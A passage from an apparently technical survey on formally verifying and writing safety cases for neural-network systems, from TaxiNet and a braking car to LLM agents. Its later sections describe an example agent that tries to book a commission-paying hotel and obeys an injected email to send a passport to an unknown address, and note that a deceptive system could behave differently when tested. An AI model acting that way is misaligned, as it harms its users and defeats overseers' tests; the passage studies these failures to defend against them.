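In their two-state illustration, the error probability is 0.2 from one state and 0.1 from the other, and φ requires that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst case is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, so ten scenarios have an error probability of at most 0.84. (The paper gives ε as 0.15, which is too low for these numbers.)

For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark, they proved the rule's conditions for ε = 0.306. The bound is 0.52 after two scenarios, 0.84 after five and 0.97 after ten. For bright light alone they could use ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.10 after ten scenarios and 0.63 after 100. In a second study, on a simulated race car, the bound is zero for any number of straight segments. It rises to 0.13 per segment when right turns are allowed and to 0.74 when left turns are also allowed.

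Watson and colleagues say that these probabilities come from very simplified models and should be "taken with a grain of salt". A designer can still use the bounds to decide which conditions to exclude or improve. The analysis also assumes that the lighting changes only between scenarios, so it doesn't cover an aircraft passing through short shadows.

### Allowing for limited data

A confusion matrix contains estimates from a finite number of images, and a safety probability computed from it can be too high. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each probability with an interval. They studied a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle:

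1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Compute a confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin. By the union bound, 95% confidence in 40 intervals at once requires 99.875% confidence in each.
3. Widen each interval, because the detection probability also changes within a bin. The amount comes from a logistic curve fitted to all the data.
4. Compute the lowest and highest probability of safety that any values inside the intervals allow.

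A test of this method used the driving simulator CARLA and the object detector YOLO11. The car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. At every bin width tested, the computed range contained the 95% confidence interval from these runs. The ranges from models with single estimated probabilities never contained the true value. Without the third step, the method worked only for narrow bins.

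The theorem behind the method assumes that the detection probability varies within each bin by no more than the logistic curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their studies, but they have not proved it.

### Errors that persist from frame to frame

Both Markov models also assume that once the state and the condition are known, earlier errors give no information about the next one. Persistent glare would violate this assumption.

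Suppose a car crashes only if its detector misses the obstacle in ten images in a row, and the detector misses it in 10% of images overall. If the misses are independent, the chance of a crash is 10⁻¹⁰. If the detector instead misses every image in the 10% of approaches with glare and none in the others, the chance is 10%, even though the confusion matrix would be the same in both cases.

Engineers can test the assumption with recorded runs. For each state and condition, they compare the error rate just after an error with the rate just after a correct estimate. If the detector misses 10% of images taken 30 to 35 metres from the obstacle, but 80% of those that follow a miss, the assumption is false. Neither Watson nor Cleaveland and their colleagues report such a test.

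Correlation also makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 images from 500 runs, so a 5-metre bin contains eight or nine images from each run. If each run's images in a bin all succeed or fail together, the bin has only 500 independent samples, and its interval should be about three times as wide.

If the test fails, the designer can add the cause to the state, for example by modelling "glare" and "no glare" separately with a probability of switching between them. If the cause is unknown, the designer can add the previous estimate to the state instead, which captures some of the effect but makes the model larger. *The missing link* (2021) uses sequences as the basic unit in a safety case for driving. For example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle can produce a wrong estimate of its speed, and the car may then turn left in front of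 it. The safety case then needs an additional formula to link the probability of such a pattern to the error rates in single frames.

Errors can also be correlated within one observation. In a controlled experiment in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026), a hidden event disturbed several features of a scene at once, but the estimator treated them as independent. To reach the same coverage, it had to return sets of possible states up to 4.6 times larger than necessary. Wrongly assuming independence made this estimator more cautious, whereas in the glare example it makes the estimate miss nearly all of the risk.

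### Weighting cells by how often they occur

Coverage by volume ignores how often inputs occur. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, weight each cell by its operational profile, the probability that the next input in real use falls in that cell. The overall failure probability is

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the weight of cell i and λᵢ is the network's failure probability inside it. Suppose the braking car's camera fails in 1% of images beyond 20 metres and 0.01% of closer ones, and that 5% of its images come from beyond 20 metres. Then λ is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.01%, or about 0.06%. If the car moves to a route where half of its images come from beyond 20 metres, λ rises to about 0.5%, although the camera is the same.

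If a verifier has proved every answer in a cell correct, λᵢ = 0 for that cell in this sum. If the proof covers 80% of a cell and inputs are spread evenly within it, λᵢ is at most 20%. For the other cells, Dong and colleagues estimate λᵢ by random sampling.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on classifiers with two inputs. For the first, with 62,500 cells, they estimated a failure probability of 0.49%, but the classifier misclassified 1.8% of its test data. For the second, the figures were 0.83% and 8%. They take the gap as a sign that the classifiers are robust. But the failure probability, λ, is by definition the error rate on inputs from real use, so if the test data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, the two figures should roughly agree.

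The gap probably arises because the method treats the classifier's own majority answer as correct in cells that contain no data, so a cell where the classifier is always wrong counts as having no errors. The published upper confidence limits don't help, because the limit for the first classifier is also 0.49%. The calculation appears to add 1.96 times the listed variance, but the formula requires the square root of the variance. Unless the listed figure is really a standard deviation, the limit should be about 0.9%.

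Images have too many dimensions for a full set of cells, so Dong and colleagues compress them with a generative model, estimate the operational profile in the compressed space and check a random sample of small regions. If the profile changes, they suggest estimating it again from the images the system records in use. This needs no labels, but it updates only the weights. If the new route also has fog, the old values of λᵢ may be wrong too.

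### Conformal bounds on perception error

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a bound on the next one. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes the standard version, which for the braking car's camera works as follows:

1. Collect n images with known true distances that played no part in training.
2. Compute the error |x̂ − x| for each image and sort the errors.
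3. Choose an acceptable miss probability δ, and let q be the error at rank (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. The next error is then at most q with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

With 99 images and δ = 10%, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.5 metres, the camera will meet its contract on the next image with probability at least 90%. The method needs no model of the camera and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but the old and new errors must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution.

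Conformal prediction still needs large samples. The rank in step 3 must not exceed n, so n must be at least 1/δ − 1, or about 3.6 billion images for δ = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of images the engineer might have collected. With 99 images, the largest error bounds the next one with 99% probability on average, but an unlucky set gives a bound that is too low. To be 95% confident that the bound from a particular set holds for 99% of new images, the engineer needs 299 independent images. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this stronger kind of guarantee, which requires independent errors from one distribution.

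The guarantee also does not hold separately for each condition. If 5% of images show fog, a 95% bound could fail on every foggy image. Successive images from one drive are not independent, so an engineer can use the largest error in each complete drive as a single sample. This gives a bound for the whole next drive.

### When the environment shifts

All these methods assume that future data resemble the data already collected. For conformal prediction, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. A new road therefore does not reduce coverage if the camera's errors there follow the same distribution as before.

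For very small risks, however, even a slight shift can be serious. Suppose a bound held in 99.9999% of drives, and 1% of drives now take place in a kind of fog missing from the calibration data. The distance between the calibration and current distributions may be as large as 1%, so the guarantee drops to just under 99%, and the guaranteed limit on the failure probability rises from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

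Robust conformal prediction enlarges the bound in advance. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) covers every distribution within a chosen statistical distance of the calibration distribution, but calibration data can't show how large that distance must be to cover next winter. Adaptive conformal inference, which *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) lists among the alternatives, adjusts the bound during operation. It requires the true physical distance after each estimate and controls the miss rate only in the long run, so a car could crash before the bound has adapted.

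The controller can cause a shift too. If the engineer widens the error bound, the braking car drives more slowly and takes more of its images close to the obstacle, where the camera's errors may differ. The old calibration data then no longer represent what the camera sees. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) addresses a similar problem in predicting other agents' movements. It computes a separate bound for each small region of inputs and assumes that the error distribution changes little within a region.

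An engineer can add a term to the sum of risks for the chance that the car meets unfamiliar conditions and no monitor reacts. If the car meets unfamiliar weather once in 1,000 hours, the monitor must miss it less than once in 1,000 encounters to keep this term below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, all in kinds of weather that the original data did not include.

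## Writing the safety case and checking it

A safety case combines proofs, tests and risk estimates into one argument. It starts from a top claim and splits it into sub-claims that together imply it, until each remaining claim has evidence or is stated as an assumption. Engineers often draw these claims as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning steps, evidence and assumptions. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier case for the ACAS Xu Safety Net in this notation. That case's core argument is that exact agreement with the original table counts as meeting the specification.

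### A claim tree for the braking car

The tree below assumes a camera error of at most 0.5 metres. It also leaves room for imperfect software and brakes.

- Top claim: in its operating domain, the car hits an obstacle less than once in a million hours.
  - A. As long as B and C hold, the car stays at least 1 metre from the obstacle.
    - A1. For every x ≥ 1, every estimate within 0.5 metres of x and every rounding error up to 0.25 in the value entering the ReLU, twice the commanded speed is at most x − 1. *Proved*
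    - A2. If A1 holds and the car starts a second with x ≥ 1, then x ≥ 1 throughout that second. *Proved*
  - B. The car and its surroundings behave as assumed.
    - B1. The camera's error is at most 0.5 metres when the controller uses the estimate. *Tested*
    - B2. In any second, the car drives at most twice the commanded distance. *Tested*
    - B3. Obstacles don't move, and each is at least 1 metre away when the car first meets it. *Assumed*
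  - C. The car runs the network that the proof is about.
    - C1. The network file and the scaling of its input match the verified ones. *Tested*
    - C2. Rounding changes the value entering the ReLU by at most 0.25. *Tested*
  - D. If the camera or the motors fail, the car still stops in time.
    - D1. The monitor raises the alarm before the car carries out a dangerous command. *Tested*
    - D2. The brakes then stop the car. *Tested*
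    - D3. No single cause defeats both the camera and the monitor. *Assumed*

A1 follows from two lines of algebra. The estimate is at most x + 0.5, so the ReLU's input is at most 0.5(x + 0.5) − 1 + 0.25 = 0.5x − 0.5. Doubling this bound gives x − 1.

The factor of two in A1 makes B2 testable. The original proof required the car to drive exactly the commanded distance, which no real car does. The network leaves enough margin for the car to drive up to twice the commanded distance, and track tests can easily show that the car stays within that limit.

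Only two of the ten leaves are proved. D3 is false for the car as described so far because its monitor doesn't detect a constant camera error, so the designer has to add a second sensor or withdraw the top claim.

Every leaf without a proof needs an owner, meaning a person or team who has to keep it true, and a test that could show it to be false:

| Leaf | Owner | Test | Repeat when |
|---|---|---|---|
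| B1 | Camera team | Compare estimates with surveyed distances on many separate drives, in each kind of weather | The camera, its software or the route changes |
| B2 | Motor and brake team | Measure the distance driven each second on dry, wet and sloping roads | The tyres, load or motors change |
| B3 | Whoever approves routes | Search driving logs for moving or suddenly appearing obstacles | Someone adds a route |
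| C1 | Release manager | Compare the installed network and scaling constants with the verified ones | Every release |
| C2 | Embedded software team | Compare the car's processor with exact arithmetic on the same inputs | The compiler, processor or number format changes |
| D1, D2 | Monitor team | Inject faults on a test track and measure where the car stops | The monitor, brakes or top speed changes |
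| D3 | Safety engineer | Run the monitor on recorded camera failures | A new kind of failure appears |

### How the proof and the product come apart

A1 is a statement about a formula, and the car runs a program. Four things can separate them.

The first is rounding. At the speeds this car reaches, single-precision arithmetic causes errors of a few millionths of a metre per second, far below the 0.25 that A1 allows. But suppose the designer had used the weakest assumption, x̂ ≤ 2x, as the camera's contract. At 4 metres, an estimate of 8 gives a speed of exactly 3, which leaves exactly 1 metre. If the processor returns 3.0000002 instead, the car violates its invariant. This wouldn't hurt anyone, but the theorem would no longer apply to the car.

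Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for such cases deliberately in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They found inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims, which were wrong because the verifier's model of the network left out rounding errors. They also constructed networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong answers. So a company that buys a network can't assume that rounding errors will be as harmless as in a network trained in good faith. The remedy is to put the rounding error into the query, as A1 does, or to use a verifier that rounds every bound in the safe direction.

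Quantisation changes the network more. Engineers often replace 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones to save memory and time. If the car stores its distance estimate in one byte, in steps of 0.4 metres, the estimate shifts by up to 0.2 metres and the value entering the ReLU by up to 0.1, which is also within the slack. For a larger network the effect is hard to work out by hand, so an engineer should verify the quantised network itself, or use a verifier to bound the difference between the two networks over the whole domain.

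Retraining produces a new function that the old proof does not cover, and rerunning the verifier is only part of re-verification. Suppose the weight changes from 0.5 to 0.52. At 100 metres, with an estimate of 100.5 and the full rounding error, twice the commanded speed is now about 103, so A1 fails. The new network would pass if the rounding error were at most 0.2 and the car overshot by at most 50%. But B2 and C2 would then be stricter, and two other teams would have to check whether their old tests still support them.

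Scaling is the easiest of the four to miss. Suppose the network's input is the distance divided by 100, so that the trained formula is ReLU(50u − 1) with u = x̂/100. Someone fits a camera with a shorter range and changes the divisor to 50, so the network receives twice the value it should. When the obstacle is 10 metres away and the estimate is 10.5, the car drives at 9.5 metres per second and ends up half a metre from the obstacle. C1 mentions the scaling separately because changing it doesn't change the network file or its hash.

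### Proofs that a second program can check

Verifiers also have bugs, as the wrong answers in VNN-COMP show. Running two verifiers helps, unless both misread the network file in the same way. It is better for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

For ReLU networks, such a proof can be a list of cases with a few multipliers for each. To prove A1, the verifier has to show that no values satisfy all the constraints together with 2v > x − 1. Let ε be the rounding error. If the ReLU is active, v = 0.5x̂ − 1 + ε, and the constraints include:

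x − x̂ + 1 − 2ε < 0 (the violation)
x̂ − x − 0.5 ≤ 0 (the camera's contract)
ε − 0.25 ≤ 0 (the rounding limit)

Multiplying these inequalities by 1, 1 and 2 and adding them gives 0 < 0, which is false, so this case is impossible. If the ReLU is inactive, v = 0, so the violation is x − 1 < 0. Adding 1 − x ≤ 0 to this also gives 0 < 0.

Finding the right cases and multipliers can take days, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and a test that the cases cover every possibility. The checker should use exact fractions, since the sums come to exactly zero and a rounding error could change the result. The proof of a hard query can still be very long, because it needs an entry for every case the search did not rule out earlier.

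An engineer with a checked proof has to justify trusting a short checker rather than a large verifier. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies a similar principle to AI-based tools in aviation organisations. It states that a tool may not need qualification, a formal assessment of its reliability, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An unchecked tool that a safety activity relies on should be qualified in proportion to the risk.

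The checker confirms that a query has no solution. It can't tell whether the query was the right one.

### Writing the specification once

The Vehicle language of Daggitt and colleagues deals with part of that remaining problem, because the network verifier and the theorem prover both work from one specification. The engineer writes the property in physical units and makes the scaling part of it. For the car it would amount to:

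for every x̂ from 0.5 to 100.5, speed(x̂/100) ≤ max(0, 0.5x̂ − 0.75)

Here "speed" refers to the network, including rounding errors. The compiler turns this line into queries for the verifier about the network's scaled input, while the theorem prover gets the property in metres. For the car, combining this property with x̂ ≤ x + 0.5 gives 2v ≤ x − 1, which is A1.

If the specification divides by 100 but the car's software divides by 50, both tools will still accept the proof, so C1 needs its test either way.

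### What the aviation regulator asks for

Engineers of conventional aviation software start from requirements and refine them until they can trace each piece of code to one. Neural networks don't fit this process well because, as Delseny and colleagues put it, data rather than instructions essentially determine their behaviour. EASA has responded by adding objectives for data, training and the trained model. These are currently set out in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 of its concept paper. Level 1 covers systems that assist people, and Level 2 covers systems that act under human oversight.

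Four of its demands matter most for a case built on local proofs:

- Coverage of the operating domain. The applicant must show that verification is complete, including edge and corner cases.
- Generalisation bounds. The applicant must give a number for how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on the data used to develop it.
- Requirements-based verification. The applicant must check the network against stated requirements, once after training and again after integrating it into the product.
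- Stability. The applicant must verify that the network behaves stably over the whole domain.

None of this is settled law. Issue 02 appeared in March 2024 and Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) set a 12 August deadline for comments on the new issue and said it adds material on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may run without a person present. Christensen and colleagues used Issue 02's numbering because the proposal could still change. A separate rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, dates from November 2025. Under the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, that rulemaking is based on Issue 02. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

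The industry standard also appears unfinished from the published record. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it together as ARP6983 / ED-324. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification* reported that Draft 7 had gone out for open consultation. SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave a target publication date of June 2026, but Christensen and colleagues still called the standard "forthcoming" in their 2026 paper. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a target of June 2027 for the supporting material. A safety case that cites ED-324 should therefore state which draft it follows.

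### Exhaustive checking as evidence

Christensen and colleagues map their Safety Nets onto EASA's objectives one by one. Their evidence is an exhaustive check of the grid points. The mapping is their own interpretation, not a ruling by EASA.

| Objectives in Issue 02 | What the sweep supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation bounds (LM-04, LM-14) | A gap of exactly zero on the grid | Inputs between grid points, which the system rounds |
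| Requirements-based verification (LM-10, IMP-11) | A comparison with the table at every grid point | Whether the table is right, and whether the aircraft's processor gives the same answers |
| Stability (LM-12, IMP-09) | Every edge and corner case on the grid | Whether a small sensor error can change the advisory |
| Robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13, IMP-10) | The same cases, plus a range check for inputs outside the domain | What the aircraft does when the range check fails |
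| Completeness (LM-16, IMP-12) | An exact count of inputs, and a check for gaps and overlaps | Whether the declared domain matches real flights |

The claim about generalisation is the strongest. EASA acknowledges that statistical bounds are often too loose for large networks, and the sweep replaces them with an exact result. Proposed Issue 03 splits the objective into a bound stated in advance and a check made afterwards. Christensen and colleagues argue that the sweep meets the second part but concede that, for large networks, statistical bounds are still too loose to meet the first.

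The stability claim is weaker. If stability means that a small change in the input shouldn't cause a large change in the output, checking each grid point separately doesn't establish it. The sweep shows that the Safety Net changes its advisory exactly where the table does. A slight error in bearing can still move the aircraft's state to the next grid point, where the table may list a different turn.

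If the aircraft's processor rounds differently from the workstation used for the published timings, the network could give a new wrong answer at a grid point with no stored exception. Repeating the whole sweep on the aircraft's processor would close this gap, and it would not take long. On the workstation's CPU, one decision takes about 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, so the sweep would take under a minute for HCAS and about half an hour for VCAS. On a processor a hundred times slower, the VCAS sweep would take about two days.

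Completeness depends on how the applicant defines the domain. Christensen and colleagues define it by the network's inputs. They mention another definition that includes weather and the pilot's reaction time, and treat the two as equivalent for their purposes. That is reasonable for checking agreement with a table, but not for claiming that aircraft don't collide, because a three-second pilot delay was enough to break Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS. HCAS also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, whereas the standards for the real system cover speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,000 feet per second.

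None of this transfers to the braking car's camera, which has no table of right answers. Its generalisation bound would have to come from sampled images, which would make it uncertain. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have so far fitted machine learning into the conventional aviation process only up to assurance level C, and only for selected applications such as a classifier for runway signs. Levels A and B are stricter because they cover functions whose failure is more dangerous.

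### Questions for a reviewer

EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants questions such as "What should the system not be used for?" A safety case built on local proofs also calls for more specific questions. A bad answer to either of the first two makes the rest of the case irrelevant.

| Question | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Does the proved property imply the system claim? | The ACAS Xu networks can satisfy a proved property at every decision and still steer a drone into a collision |
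| Who checked the specification, and against what? | A network matches its table perfectly, but the table gives bad advice |
| Do the verified cells cover every input that the contracts allow? | The camera may return 200 metres, but the proof stops at 100 |
| Why is each verified range as narrow as it is? | The latent variables vary by only ±0.01, so the proof covers hardly more than one image per distance |
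| Which tool, in which mode, produced each "proved", and has a second program checked it? | A bug or a merely probabilistic mode produced the verdict |
| Does the proof allow for rounding on the processor in the product? | A near-tie between two advisories goes the other way in flight |
| What has changed since the proof, including the scaling constants? | The hash of the network still matches, but its inputs have doubled |
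| How many independent drives do the test images come from? | Thirty thousand images show one road on one afternoon |
| What could defeat the sensor and the monitor together? | Glare blinds both, so multiplying their failure rates understates the risk |
| Where is the system when the alarm sounds, and can the fallback still save it? | The monitor is right, but the car no longer has room to brake |
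| Which leaf has no owner, or a test that could never fail? | An assumption has become false and nobody was responsible for noticing |

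## Applying the method to large general-purpose AI systems

The networks in the case studies so far take a few physical quantities or one camera's images as input. A large language model takes text, and an agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to send emails, run code or make payments. An engineer can still start from a system claim, derive what each part must guarantee, add monitors and write a safety case. But nobody can cover the operating domain with verified cells, and following the system's dynamics works only for parts with explicit rules.

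### Counting prompts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10²³⁶ cells for the small greyscale image.

Proofs about small balls around single prompts don't help much. The model's first layer replaces each token with its embedding, a vector from a table, so a verifier could in principle analyse a small ball around one prompt's embeddings, as it does with an image's pixels. But the table has only 100,000 entries, scattered over a space that often has thousands of dimensions. If the ball's radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other entry, the ball contains no prompt except the one at its centre. The proof then covers one prompt and infinitely many vectors that no text produces, so "Delete the file"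 and "Remove the file" would need separate proofs.

It makes more sense to count changed tokens. Changing one token of a 1,000-token prompt gives about 10⁸ variants, and changing two gives about 5 × 10¹⁵. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies these neighbourhoods by randomised smoothing. For each harmful prompt, it takes a million random samples, counts how many the system detects as harmful, and uses the count to derive a bound for attacks that change tokens or add a suffix. All the experiments, with 50 prompts per configuration, took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. Each certificate has 99% confidence, so the union bound guarantees only 50% confidence that all 50 are right.

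### No distance to measure

For camera images, engineers avoided reasoning about every pixel by describing the scene with a few state variables. Nobody has such a description for text in general. The meaning of an email, for example, can depend on who sent it and what the reader already knows. A perception contract won't work either, because it compares the network's estimate with a measured true value, and nobody can measure the intention behind a request the way a surveyor measures the distance to an obstacle.

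The safety argument also needs a model of the dynamics. The braking car moves from x to x − v, but no agreed equation gives the state of a company after an agent has emailed its customers. An airport can also restrict a taxiing aircraft to surveyed runways, whereas users extend a language model's operating domain whenever they paste in a new kind of document or connect a new tool.

### Moving the proof to the boundary

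We can prove the braking car safe from the properties of its radar, speed limiter and motion, without verifying its network. Suppose the radar's reading r is within 0.5 metres of the true distance x, and the limiter caps the speed at r − 1.5, or at zero if that is negative. Since r is at most x + 0.5, the speed never exceeds x − 1, so the car keeps x ≥ 1 whatever the network commands.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general version of this idea. An AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

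- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. For the car, this is the equation of motion and the radar's error bound.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as x ≥ 1.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The guarantee may cover the AI's output instead of the AI itself, so the network can remain a black box. One example is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof would be about the synthesiser, so it would hold regardless of who or what wrote the order.

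"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated red-teaming, in which a tool searches for inputs that make the system misbehave, is level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can report after a finite run how much of the state space it has not yet covered. If the state space is the set of possible prompts, practically all of it would remain uncovered.

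Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that composition is difficult because many AI components have no formal specification. They point to methods that infer contracts between components automatically. The algorithm that derived TaxiNet's weakest assumption did this, but its coarsest model had only nine true states. They also suggest that a claim about a whole system, such as a car, can be easier to formalise than one about a component, such as its object detector. This is true when the harm is a collision, but it helps less with a chatbot, where the harm may be bad advice.

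### The dispute over world models

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

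The same is true of every proof in the earlier case studies, and the braking car's safety case has eight leaves that no proof covers. A conditional proof is still useful if someone can test its conditions, so Dickson's objection is much stronger where nobody can. For example, predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body, with an estimated 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes such proposals as requiring "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

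A reader replied to Dickson that the DNA proposal was narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted a machine that can't make *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require simulating anybody. That correction is fair, but it brings back the coverage problem, because a proof that the machine rejects every sequence on a list doesn't cover harmful sequences missing from the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the complexity objection by noting that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only 37%, so an agent that works for a long time needs a very accurate model. To account for human behaviour, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving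 the policy safe for all of them. This can easily become too pessimistic, as in the aircraft analysis that included an intruder deliberately chasing its target. For an AI system that answers questions, no answer could be proved harmless if the set included everything a reader might do with it.

They also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a plan needs only one route that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover all of them. Finally, they reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that these are at least written down in a world model. This is a good reason to build such models, although the written assumptions may still be untestable.

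Dickson also objects that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether a proof they received is about the system that answers them. Remote attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about which program it is running, partly solves this problem for small pieces of software, but the user must then trust the processor.

### Proofs for each action

An agent's tool calls are easier to specify than its text, because each call has a name and arguments that software can record. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, use this to enforce agreements with agents that nobody has verified. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to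 the consulate. Every tool call goes through four steps:

1. The agent requests the call, such as a booking at Hotel Aurora for at most €900, and attaches a proof.
2. The Airlock, a sandbox that controls all the agent's access to the outside, works out what the proof has to show. It uses the contract and a model of what the tool can do.
3. A small program checks the proof.
4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes the call. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason.

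For the budget, the state is s, the amount committed so far. A booking of at most m euros is allowed exactly when s + m ≤ 2,000, so after the €900 booking the agent can commit another €1,100. The condition s ≤ 2,000 is an inductive invariant, as x ≥ 1 was for the car. The Airlock records s, so no camera has to estimate it.

In the example session, the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and it tries to comply. The Airlock blocks both calls without detecting the agent's motive in the first case or the deception in the second. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold for every agent, including a malicious one, but they stress that this does not verify the model. VerSAILLE, by contrast, verifies before operation that one network always stays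 inside a control envelope. Because the Airlock checks each action, retraining the agent requires no new safety argument, but the agent can't act unless it finds a proof.

The guarantee depends on the proof checker, the Airlock's software, the tool descriptions and the meaning of the clauses. A model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels from photos and reviews, and the contract treats its ratings as correct. If flattering photos lead the model to give a bad hotel an 8, the agent can book it without breaking the contract.

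*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies assume-guarantee contracts to the sequence of an agent's tool calls. In its refund example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantees that the agent stays within the authorised refund limit. Under the paper's definition, an agent that exceeds the limit still satisfies the contract if the policy service fails later. Abadi and Lamport closed this gap for ordinary programs, and a supervisor can avoid it by acting on the first violation.

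Contracts can also require a response, such as an eventual answer to every refund request. A monitor can enforce such a requirement only if the contract sets a deadline. Without one, an agent that has ignored a customer for a year has not yet violated the contract, because it could still answer later.

When several agents work together, their failures may be correlated, just as glare can cause both a camera and its monitor to fail. Copies of one model, for example, may all make the same mistake. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) therefore aims to certify the combined system's reliability without assuming that the agents fail independently. The paper notes that classical software contracts don't transfer directly to agents, because prompts replace typed interfaces and the agents' behavior is stochastic.

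### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

One can bound how often a model fails on prompts from a stated distribution without covering every prompt. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw independent prompts, count the acceptable answers, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval that contains the true rate with a chosen confidence. If none of 300 prompts produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 1%, so a service that answers a million such prompts a day could still fail on up to 10,000 of them.

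Such certificates can also establish that a model is unsafe. *BEAVER* (2025) samples 300 prompts for each task and computes guaranteed bounds for each prompt, so only the choice of prompts is random. For each of five models, it finds with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts in its privacy test are risky. These contexts combine ordinary requests with system prompts designed to make the model misbehave, so the figure doesn't apply to typical users.

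Certifying a model's behaviour on even a single prompt is difficult, because the model usually chooses each token of its answer at random. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that ordinary sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of a harmful answer, since such answers are rare in well-trained models. Its method steers the model towards harmful answers, which raises the lower bound while keeping it rigorous. A higher lower bound can help show that a model is dangerous, but a safety argument needs an upper bound on the same probability.

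The weak point of all these certificates is that they assume a fixed distribution of inputs. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of a language model that judges another model's answers. The bound applies only while the judged model's weights, system prompt, text generation method and prompt distribution stay the same. That distribution may include attacks, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working. The model can also cause a shift. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave differently in it. Even a perfectly computed interval would then describe only the system's behaviour in tests.

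### What frontier developers' safety cases rest on

The companies that build the most capable models rely mainly on tests and safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies. The policies describe how the companies evaluate models for severe risks and reduce those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability.

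On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any such frontier run continues. It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. The guidelines cover training but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

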